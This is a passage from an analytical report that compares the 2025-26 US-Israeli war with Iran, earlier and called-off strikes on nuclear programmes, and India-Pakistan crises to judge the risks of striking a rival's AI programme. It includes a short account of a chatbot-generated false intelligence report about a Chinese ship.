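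The fighting soon drew in other countries and armed groups. Hezbollah began firing at Israel in early March, and Israel sent troops into southern Lebanon. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, started firing missiles at Israel on 28 March. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran after it attacked them.

In 2026 Iran could still have sent a small, well-signalled reply, but it no longer had a reason to. In June 2025 it could hope that a limited response would leave its government in power. In February 2026 its enemies killed the head of state and told the public to remove the rest of the government, so restraint offered little protection. Iran could not seriously threaten American territory with missiles, but it could make the war expensive for American allies and for everyone who bought oil.

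The threats also became more severe. On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not meet his terms. The White House denied that it was considering nuclear weapons, and later that day Trump announced a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated.

The ceasefire began on 8 April, and Israel bombed Lebanon heavily the same day, killing at least 357 people. The United States and Israel said the ceasefire did not cover Lebanon, but Iran and the Pakistani mediators disagreed. Iran closed the strait again, talks in Islamabad failed, and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports on 13 April. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April, but some attacks continued. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike on 17 May damaged electrical equipment at a nuclear power plant in the Emirates, which had to use backup diesel generators.

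On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a broader settlement. According to Iran's account of the draft, Iran promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and could dilute its highly enriched uranium at home. The United States lifted its blockade, and Iran was supposed to reopen the strait. Within days the two sides were attacking each other again. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reports that they agreed to stop the attacks and let ships pass safely.

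That agreement lasted until 8 July. Iran attacked three commercial ships in the strait, Trump declared the memorandum over, and American forces struck 80 targets in Iran. Iran retaliated against bases across the region and killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The United States then restored its blockade.

These attempts at peace broke down over Lebanon and the strait, which had not been the main issues in the nuclear talks before the war. By closing the strait, Iran had gained new leverage that it did not want to give up, and the United States had gained leverage with its blockade. Horizontal escalation had therefore made the war harder to end as well as larger, because a nuclear agreement would no longer settle everything the two sides were fighting about.

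### The position in December 2026

The war continues, though the heaviest fighting has stopped. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) says the two countries traded limited strikes in September, after the memorandum formally expired in August. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with no breakthrough* (2026) reports that mediators in Qatar had obtained revised proposals by early November, but no agreement.

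By then Trump had lost some of his freedom to escalate. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, and many voters cited the war. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reports that Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks. Even so, the US continued small strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island, and Iran continued drone and missile attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait.

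ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the talks were stalled in early December, the American blockade was still in force and Iran still claimed control of the strait. British maritime authorities recorded six incidents involving tankers between 4 and 6 December and classed five as attacks. Araghchi said on 6 December that there was "no trust" between the two governments, because the United States had either started a war or broken an agreement every time they negotiated.

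His complaint is partisan, but it suggests that the attacker has a commitment problem as well as the target. After two attacks during negotiations, Iran must judge whether the United States can credibly promise to stop. If the United States cannot, Iran gains little by giving up its uranium.

The IAEA can account for Iran's uranium no better than it could before the war. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant that Iran declared in June 2025 is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the sites that the attackers bombed that month. Since then the IAEA has inspected Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, most recently in September 2026, but it still cannot inspect the new plant or the uranium.

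Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential.

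### What the war has cost

The war killed thousands of Iranians, though the exact number is uncertain. A fact-finding panel commissioned by the UN examined two American strikes from the first day of the war, which killed at least 178 civilians, most of them at a primary school in the town of Minab. The panel found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, a finding the White House rejected.

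Iranian missiles killed 24 civilians in Israel during the 40 days before the April ceasefire. The Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American military deaths by late October, and the UN had counted at least 25 dead seafarers near the strait by 11 November. More than a million people in Lebanon had fled their homes by March.

The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that American operations had cost $38 billion by 1 August. In November the Pentagon told Congress that the figure was at least $48.3 billion. Neither figure includes the full economic damage. Iran's government put its losses from the first 40 days of fighting at $270 billion, about 90% of a year's national income. Shipping through the strait was still about 65% below its pre-war level in mid-November, and the head of the International Energy Agency called the disruption the greatest threat to energy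 security in history.

### Whether the 2025 strikes led to the 2026 war

The strikes of June 2025 could have helped cause the war in several ways. They left Iran with a damaged programme and perhaps enough uranium for several bombs, so its enemies still had something to fear. They led Iran to shut inspectors out of the most important sites. They also made force look low-risk, because the United States had bombed Iran without losing a soldier.

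The strikes also revealed that Iran's air defences were weak and that its leaders feared a wider war. This gave the United States and Israel good reason to think they could demand more. If they thought so, what they learned from the first strike made a second one more likely instead of bringing a settlement closer.

There is also a good case that the war had separate causes. The first strikes were aimed at Iran's leaders and armed forces, and the stated aims went far beyond the nuclear programme. Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran for decades, and Hezbollah was weaker than it had been for years. On 2 April Trump said he did not care about the highly enriched uranium, because it was underground.

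The choice of targets is weaker evidence than it looks. The attackers had already bombed the main nuclear sites, and they couldn't bomb the stockpile because they didn't know where it was. If they had given up on destroying the programme from the air, removing the government that controlled it would have been another way to deal with the same fear.

Iran's missiles were certainly a reason for Israel to attack. A Congressional Research Service note (2026) cites a 2026 article that put Iran's stock of medium-range missiles at more than 2,000. But in 2022 an American general had estimated that Iran had more than 3,000 ballistic missiles of various types, and no war followed then. Iran's security forces also killed hundreds of protesters in 2019 and again in 2022 without provoking an American attack. Missiles and repression alone were therefore not enough to lead to war, although the killing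 in January 2026 was on a much larger scale.

The June strikes may also have contributed to the unrest. They led Iran to restrict inspections, which strengthened the case for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions helped to ruin the currency and bring people into the streets. The link between the strikes and the sanctions is weak, however, because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire in October 2025, and European governments would have had to decide whether to use it even without the strikes.

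Government records could do more to separate the two explanations than anything now in public.

| Evidence | Would suggest that the 2025 strikes led to the war | Would suggest separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| American and Israeli forecasts of Iran's response | They used the attack on Al Udeid to predict another small reply | They expected a regional war and accepted the risk |
| Intelligence on Iran's programme in early 2026 | Signs of secret rebuilding, or fear of it, drove the decision | Nuclear intelligence played little part |
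| American terms in the Geneva talks | A nuclear agreement with inspections would have prevented the attack | Only the end of the missile force or the government would have been enough |

The public evidence on each point is incomplete. When Iran attacked the Gulf states, Trump said the attacks would have been no great matter even if he had known about them in advance, which does not show what he had expected. On 3 March Israel bombed what its officials called a secret nuclear weapons site, but before the war the IAEA had found no evidence of weapons work. The timing of the attack suggests either that a nuclear agreement would not have been enough or that Trump did not expect Iran to accept one he could trust.

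The 2025 strikes most plausibly made the war easier to start without making it inevitable. The aim of removing Iran's government explains the war's size better than the strikes do. As policy, the strikes failed badly if they caused the war, and even if they did not, they still failed to bring the years of quiet that their supporters could have hoped for.

### Two different answers to the four questions

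| Question | After June 2025 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target reply with force within weeks? | Yes, with hundreds of missiles at Israel and one limited attack on an American base | Yes, within hours and across the region |
| Did the exchange grow? | It grew when the United States joined, then stopped after 12 days | Yes, to more countries, shipping and energy supplies |
| Did the target rebuild? | Unknown, because inspectors could not visit the bombed sites | Still unknown in December 2026 |
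| Did another strike, or a war over the programme, follow within ten years? | Yes, after eight months | Yes, with renewed American strikes from July 2026 |

An observer applying these questions in July 2025 might well have classed the American strikes as a success with a stable outcome, but would have had to change that judgement in less than a year. The attacks of 2026 never came close to a stable outcome, and the two ceasefires that followed each broke down within three months.

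Like Iraq and Syria, Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China would be far more cautious about killing each other's leaders because both have them, so a strike on an AI programme is less likely to be followed by an attempt to destroy the government behind it. But Iran did enormous damage with conventional weapons and a favourable location, and a great power would have many more ways to widen a war, even if it never considered using a nuclear weapon.

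The target's view of the attacker's aims would matter just as much. Iran limited its reply to an attack on its nuclear programme but spread the war after an attack on its government. A government that had staked its future on AI might see little difference between an attack on its AI programme and an attack on itself. If it believed that its rival meant to dominate it permanently, it could see the loss of its best data centres as the start of an attempt to end its independence.

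An attacker would also find it harder to account for AI models than for Iran's missing uranium. The owner of a trained model can copy its files and store them in many places before an attack. Inspectors with access to the uranium could weigh it, but they could not establish with the same confidence that a state had handed over or deleted every copy of a model. The attacker might therefore begin to fear a hidden programme soon after the strike, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again after only eight months.

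## Strikes on nuclear programmes compared, and strikes that were called off

Before June 2025, attackers had destroyed nuclear sites in peacetime only twice, in Iraq and in Syria, and neither government retaliated. Iran has been attacked twice since then and retaliated both times. Other possible comparisons are attacks made during wars and attacks that governments planned but called off. The attacks that were called off are more useful for judging a strike on an AI programme, because several of the target countries could have fought a major war in response, and two of them had nuclear weapons.

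### What the statistical studies measure

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) used the known cases from 1941 to 2000 to test statistically when a state is more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It was more likely when the two states had previously been in a violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests differed widely.

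Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate the effect of earlier violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Another team reran their data and code in 2020 and got the same figures. If the estimate is a coefficient in a logit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, earlier violence multiplies the odds of an attack or a serious plan by about 17. The 95% range runs from about 2 to more than 120, so the effect is probably large, but its size is very uncertain. The range is wide because the events are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts "more than a dozen" attacks since 1941.

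In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether attacks delay a bomb. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian heavy water plant that the German nuclear programme relied on, and the plant lost a few months' production. In 1991, the United States did not attack some Iraqi sites because it did not know about them.

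Neither study estimates how often the target retaliates. The wartime attacks would be little help in estimating this, because the target was already fighting. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps write that only two strikes since 1941 had come in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Until 2025, those two raids were therefore the only cases from which to estimate the rate of retaliation in peacetime.

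Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks delayed nuclear programmes most when they came long before a bomb was imminent, which is also when international law supports them least. Bas and Coe suggest that governments tend to wait instead. In their model, a state has imperfect information about another's nuclear programme and attacks only when a bomb seems close. They report that the evidence fits this pattern, contrary to earlier studies. The model also produces "mistaken" preventive wars, because the state can misjudge the programme's progress.

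If governments treat AI the same way, they will strike late, after the target has trained strong models and copied them to many places. A late strike would achieve less and hit a government that believed it was about to succeed.

Research covering the attacks of 2025 and 2026 has so far relied more on case studies than on statistics. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran's ability to move quickly towards a bomb did not protect the country, and that using it as a threat risked provoking the attack Iran wanted to avoid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes that even a full-scale air war cannot destroy a programme as large as Iran's without ground troops. Both findings are consistent with the modest delays found in the older study.

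The older studies also help to explain the timing of the Iran strikes. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other openly. In 2024 the two countries attacked each other's territory directly for the first time, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next year. A single case can't confirm a statistical result, but this one suggests that a strike on an AI programme is more likely after a military clash, for instance over Taiwan, than during a period of calm. The target country would then already be angry and partly mobilised when the strike came.

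### How little a handful of cases can show

Neither Iraq nor Syria replied militarily to the strike on it. If r is the true share of strikes that bring a military reply, the chance that two in a row go unanswered is (1 − r)², which falls below 5% only when r is above about 78%. These two cases therefore do not rule out, at the usual 95% standard, that three targets in four would fight back.

| Strikes in a row with no military reply | Highest rate of retaliation the record allows (95% bound) |
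|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Two other strikes on Iraq do not fit easily in the sample, because they followed a war that had never properly ended. According to Fuhrmann, the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and American and British forces hit a plant with machine tools for centrifuges in December 1998. After the 1998 bombing, Iraq fired regularly at American and British aircraft patrolling its skies. Any claim that these strikes drew no retaliation would have to explain why that firing was not a response to them.

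The Iranian cases raise the estimated rate of retaliation. If we count the raids of 1981 and 2007, the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 as separate strikes, and the joint attack of February 2026, three of the five strikes brought a military reply. That gives a rate of 60%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to be informative. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the five strikes as independent, when three of them hit the same country within nine months.

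Crises in general provide many more cases. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) analysed 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019. They argue that a defender's readiness to respond with violence should depend on whether the challenger began with violence, and that military strength, allies and domestic unrest should alter this effect. These are sensible things to check before a strike. But we could still infer little about AI from the rate of retaliation in these crises, because most began over matters that threatened neither side's long-term position.

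### Why quiet aftermaths would be common anyway

A larger sample would still have selection bias, because leaders prefer to strike when they expect no serious retaliation. If they judge this at all well, most actual strikes will have quiet aftermaths even if most possible strikes would be dangerous.

If 80 of 100 possible strikes would bring a violent reply, and leaders judged each strike correctly nine times in ten, they would expect no violent reply to 18 of the 20 safe strikes and 8 of the 80 dangerous ones. If they carried out only those 26 strikes, 8 of them (about 31%) would bring a violent reply, compared with 80% of all possible strikes. Two strikes chosen this way would both avoid a violent reply almost half the time.

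An outsider can reasonably use past strikes by cautious governments to predict what will follow when another cautious government has decided to strike. A government that is still deciding should not rely on them, because the record leaves out most of the cases in which attacking would have gone badly.

This argument seems to conflict with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. They also found that a state will accept serious consequences if it feels threatened enough. If so, leaders have not been choosing only safe targets, and the calm that followed the 1981 and 2007 strikes is stronger evidence than the argument implies.

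There is good reason not to rely on that result, because the study groups actual attacks with serious consideration of an attack. A government that plans a strike and then drops it for fear of retaliation can therefore count as undeterred. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean nuclear sites partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too serious.

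Statistical studies can also miss the deterrent effect of retaliation. Signorino and Tarar (2006) explain that deterrence depends on what each side expects the other to do, but researchers usually test it with models, such as logit, that leave out those expectations. If a target has a powerful army, a rival has more reason to fear both its bomb and its retaliation. These two effects can cancel out in the data, hiding how much the threat of retaliation matters.

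Strikes that were called off offer a more direct test, since the people involved often left a record of what they feared. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett recommends case studies for rare events because they can cover close calls as well as actual events. But these records show only what leaders expected from a strike, and those expectations can be wrong, as the CIA's were about Syria in 2007.

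### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Bombing them before they were ready would have been a preventive strike, though not a counter-proliferation one, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

Many of President John F. Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy recorded the discussions, which makes this the best documented of the strikes that were called off. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him that the Soviet Union would not respond if the United States stood firm over Berlin. Kennedy thought that no Soviet government could let the United States destroy its missiles and kill its soldiers without responding. He expected it to seize West Berlin, which the United States could not defend without nuclear weapons. Two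 days later the general who would have commanded the strike admitted that it might miss some of the missiles, which Soviet forces in Cuba might then fire at American cities.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike mainly because he feared retaliation, although some advisers objected that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. He kept the air strike in reserve. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

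The strike that Kennedy called off was riskier than he knew. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and they had nearly 100 short-range nuclear warheads that they could have used against an American invasion.

Cuba is the closest case to an American or Chinese strike on the other's AI programme. Both sides had nuclear weapons, and a strike would have killed the other side's personnel. A great power's leader also reasoned that his opponent would have to respond, whatever the balance of forces, because doing nothing would be too humiliating.

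### China's nuclear programme, 1963–64 and 1969

Kennedy was also deeply worried about China, which was close to testing a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that he expected a nuclear-armed China to be more aggressive because of its form of government and ideological fervour. According to Fuhrmann, his options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

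American officials worried that China would answer a strike by attacking Taiwan or American forces and allies elsewhere in Asia, but this was not their only reason for holding back. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify serious political harm or military risk, and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than launch an unprovoked attack. They left open the option of hitting the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for some other reason.

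President Kennedy considered bombing China's nuclear sites, but no strike took place, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese one used uranium, so a strike on the sites that seemed most important might not have prevented the test. No war over the programme followed, and within eight years President Richard Nixon visited Beijing to try to improve relations.

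The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear installations in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet soldiers had fought on their border. China already had a few nuclear weapons. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration indicated that it would disapprove. Fuhrmann uses this case against the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that preventive strikes on states with nuclear weapons are hard to imagine.

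The Soviet government had reason to fear that China might fire a surviving nuclear weapon at a Soviet city or draw the Soviet army into a long war against an enormous population. It is hard to say how much these fears mattered, since the soundings may have been a bluff to push China into talks. If so, the bluff worked, because the two prime ministers met in September and border negotiations began in October.

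The threat of a Soviet strike on China in 1969 helped bring about talks, and supporters of MAIM could cite it as a case where a threat made the strike itself unnecessary. But the threat also made an accidental war more likely for several weeks. Even after the talks had been arranged, China's leaders feared that the Soviet delegation's arrival was cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put the armed forces on high alert.

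### Kahuta in the 1980s

Pakistan enriched uranium for its nuclear weapons at Kahuta. Fuhrmann records that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, sought to destroy the plant in 1982 and again in 1984, and that her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, sought to do the same in 1986–87. Both wanted to act jointly with Israel. Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but it was called off at the "last minute".

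India feared that Pakistan would answer a raid on Kahuta by attacking Indian nuclear installations. Pakistani officials considered such an attack during the 1984 crisis, and one of the most important installations, at Trombay, is on the edge of Bombay. A raid that destroyed Kahuta could therefore have ended with radiation over one of India's largest cities. Indian officials also expected foreign governments to condemn them, which Fuhrmann gives as one reason they held back. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that a raid would have led to war.

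Fear of retaliation mattered, but it is difficult to separate from fear of isolation. India's government returned to the idea of a strike three times, so it had clearly not ruled one out. In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. Pakistan still built its bomb, and tested it in May 1998 after India had tested several of its own.

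The agreement between India and Pakistan is a working precedent for the promise that Mazarr wants the United States and China to make about AI programmes. The two countries trusted each other very little when they signed it. Each could reach the other's sites, and neither gave up anything it was building. Similar lists of sites would be harder to draw up for AI, because a government can name its reactors but may not know which of a hundred commercial data centres will run the most important project next year.

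### Yongbyon, 1994

South Korea considered raiding Yongbyon, the site of North Korea's plutonium programme, as early as 1991. In 1994, while North Korea was removing fuel from its reactor there, the Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb the site. Fuhrmann quotes William Perry, the American defence secretary at the time, as later saying that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

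Nobody doubted that the bombs would hit their target, but Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days, not counting civilians. Given those figures, Perry and his colleagues put the strike aside and turned to sanctions and reinforcements. Sanctions were also dangerous, because North Korea had said it would treat them as an act of war.

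Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang in June and came back with an offer to freeze the programme. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea shut down its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted until the end of 2002. By then the United States had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb.

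North Korea produced no new plutonium for eight years under the deal, which compares well with the modest delays that Kreps and Fuhrmann found after air strikes, and the war that was estimated to cause half a million casualties did not happen. Critics can fairly say that the deal still ended with a nuclear-armed North Korea. Yongbyon is the clearest case of the threat of conventional retaliation deterring a much stronger attacker. The United States held back because of North Korea's artillery, several years before North Korea could have used a nuclear weapon.

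### What the dropped strikes add

Fear of retaliation was probably the decisive reason for calling off strikes on Cuba and Yongbyon. It was one reason among several in the cases of China in 1964 and Kahuta, and the evidence on the 1969 case is too thin to tell how much it mattered. These cases are enough to show a selection effect. Leaders called off some of the strikes most likely to start a major war, so any count of what happened after strikes leaves those out.

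Would-be attackers also repeatedly sought partners. Kennedy's envoy asked Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme, and six years later Moscow asked Washington the same. The Soviet Union wanted American help against a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s, and India wanted Israeli help against Kahuta. According to Fuhrmann, Libya hoped to bomb Israel's reactor in revenge for Osirak, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union wanted to join. A partner could share the blame and help deter retaliation, and several plans lapsed when no partner came forward. Neither the United States nor China has a partner of equal power whose refusal could restrain it in the same way.

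In most of these cases, holding back allowed a rival to become a nuclear power, as China, Pakistan and North Korea did. But no war over the programme followed within ten years in any of the five cases, and the governments that had considered attacking learned to live with what they had feared, partly because a rival's bomb did not cancel their own strength. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a rival's AI would not cancel that strength either, and holding back would again be the better choice.

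But a government that disagreed with Fearon might accept risks that Kennedy and Perry refused. It would then choose its strikes less carefully than Israel did, and their aftermaths would probably be worse than those of past strikes on nuclear programmes.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Leaders can weigh the risk of retaliation sensibly only if the threat they are responding to is real. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the American armed forces in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

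An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report (Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026). Officials cancelled the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026), a mistake they discovered shortly before the operation was due to begin (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, 2026).

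CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report had "almost started a war". That is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with China's consent and found none. China demanded an apology, did not get one, and let the matter drop. Boarding a ship by force in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than that search, but much more would still have had to happen before it led to a war with China.

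The episode is better evidence about how a strike might begin than about how one would end. It resembles the mistaken attacks in Bas and Coe's model, except that a chance error takes the place of a chance discovery. If analysts used AI tools to look for secret rebuilding after a strike on an AI programme, a similar mistake could lead to a second strike on a country that had rebuilt nothing. In the spring of 2026 officials had time to check what was on the ship, but a government that thought a hidden training run would finish within days might decide it could not wait.

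## Attacks on nuclear-armed states that stayed limited

Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Several states have used conventional force against nuclear-armed countries, and none of those attacks has led to nuclear war. India and Pakistan have fought in three major crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in June 2025 Ukraine destroyed several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

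In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear states: the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969, the Kargil war of 1999 and the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. None began as a preventive strike, but they show how governments respond to an attack on land they own or claim when both sides fear nuclear war.

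### Kargil, 1999

In the winter of 1998–99 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil. Pakistan's generals appear to have assumed that nuclear weapons would stop India from widening the war. India discovered the posts in May, sent infantry to retake them and began air strikes later that month. But it ordered its pilots to stay on its own side of the line, and kept that order in place even after losing aircraft.

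The fighting lasted until late July and killed roughly a thousand soldiers, perhaps many more. Pakistan got little support abroad, even from China. On 4 July its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask for help. President Bill Clinton insisted that Pakistan withdraw, and Sharif agreed. India had already recaptured several important peaks, so it is hard to separate the effect of American pressure from that of defeat.

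Bruce Riedel, a White House official who was at the meeting, later wrote that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed taken aback. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the army, denied the story and said Pakistan's nuclear weapons were not yet ready for use. If Riedel is right, the greatest danger at Kargil came from preparations that Pakistan's prime minister may not have known about.

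### Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan, and on 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot. India had sent soldiers on short raids across the Line of Control in 2016, but Balakot is in Pakistan, outside the disputed territory. Pakistan said the bombs had hit only trees.

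Pakistan responded the next day by dropping bombs near Indian military posts in Kashmir, and said it had deliberately aimed at open ground. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, and India's air defences hit one of their own helicopters, killing all six people on board. Reuters later reported that India had threatened to fire at least six missiles and that Pakistan had said it would respond with three times as many.

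The United States and other governments urged both sides to stop. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and neither side fired a missile. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that the two countries had come close to a nuclear exchange, but little public evidence supports this. Of the three crises, this one came closest to a stable outcome. India struck once, Pakistan made one limited reply, and India did not attack Pakistan on this scale again for six years.

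### Four days in May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India again blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militants, including two in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. It did not target the Pakistani armed forces, and it called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory".

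Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night, and there is evidence for up to four. According to the Stimson Center, the crisis could have ended there, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders evidently thought this was not enough. India's restraint may have contributed to its losses, because it had not attacked Pakistan's air defences. Any attacker that wants to look restrained may lose aircraft if it spares the defences, but if it attacks them, the strike looks like the start of a larger war.

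Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones into India, and India hit air defence radars in Pakistan, including one in Lahore. India presented its attacks as a reply in kind, but Pakistan publicly denied having sent any drones, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian attacks as new aggression. Some members of the elite complained in private that their country should have hit back sooner. In Syria in 2007, by contrast, official silence had made it easier for the government not to retaliate.

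The heaviest attacks came early on 10 May. India struck at least 11 Pakistani military sites. One was the Nur Khan air base near the capital, little more than a kilometre from the headquarters responsible for nuclear planning. Pakistan fired drones and short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases but did little visible damage. That morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned.

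On 8 May, Vice President J.D. Vance said the conflict between India and Pakistan was "fundamentally none of our business". Alarming intelligence led the United States to change its position the next day, before the heaviest strikes, and Vance telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then persuaded Pakistan to seek a ceasefire and offered to help start talks. The offer appealed to Pakistan, which has long wanted outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute. India insisted that any proposal come through the hotline between the two military headquarters. The Indian general did not take Pakistan's first call, but the two sides agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

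Trump took credit for the ceasefire, while India said it had settled the matter directly with Pakistan. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025) records that the truce broke down within hours, then resumed and was still in effect in mid-June. Fewer than 200 people had died in the conflict.

By the last night of the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, neither government could probably have told whose turn it was to retaliate. Both could have justified another round of strikes, but they chose not to launch one. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India's strike on Nur Khan was not aimed at nuclear facilities. Pakistan could still have taken it as a sign that India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear command,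 and McClafferty considers this the most serious risk of unintended escalation in the crisis.

An accident could have had the same effect. India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022 and Pakistan did not retaliate, but a similar mistake during the fighting in May 2025 would have looked deliberate.

### Whether the ceiling has risen

| | Kargil, 1999 | Balakot, 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
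| First attack | Pakistani troops occupy posts on the Indian side of the line | India bombs one site in Pakistan proper | India strikes nine sites, two of them in Punjabi cities |
| Reply | Indian ground assault and air strikes on its own side | Pakistani air strikes in Indian-controlled Kashmir | Pakistan shoots down aircraft, then sends drones |
| Highest level reached | Sustained ground and air combat in one district | Air strikes across the line and threats of missile attack | Missile strikes on air bases in both countries |
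| Length | Nearly three months | Two days | Four days |
| Deaths | A thousand or more | Few | Fewer than 200 |
| How it stopped | Pakistan withdrew | Pakistan returned a captured pilot | Ceasefire agreed by hotline |
| Part played by outsiders | Clinton pressed Pakistan to withdraw | The United States and others pressed both sides | The United States carried messages and offered help with talks |

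The limits on how far India and Pakistan would strike, and with which weapons, loosened over time. India would not fly across the Line of Control in 1999, but by 2025 it was hitting air bases across Pakistan. Deaths did not rise in step, and the 1999 Kargil conflict was by far the longest and deadliest of the three. Long-range precision weapons let both countries attack more important targets while killing fewer people.

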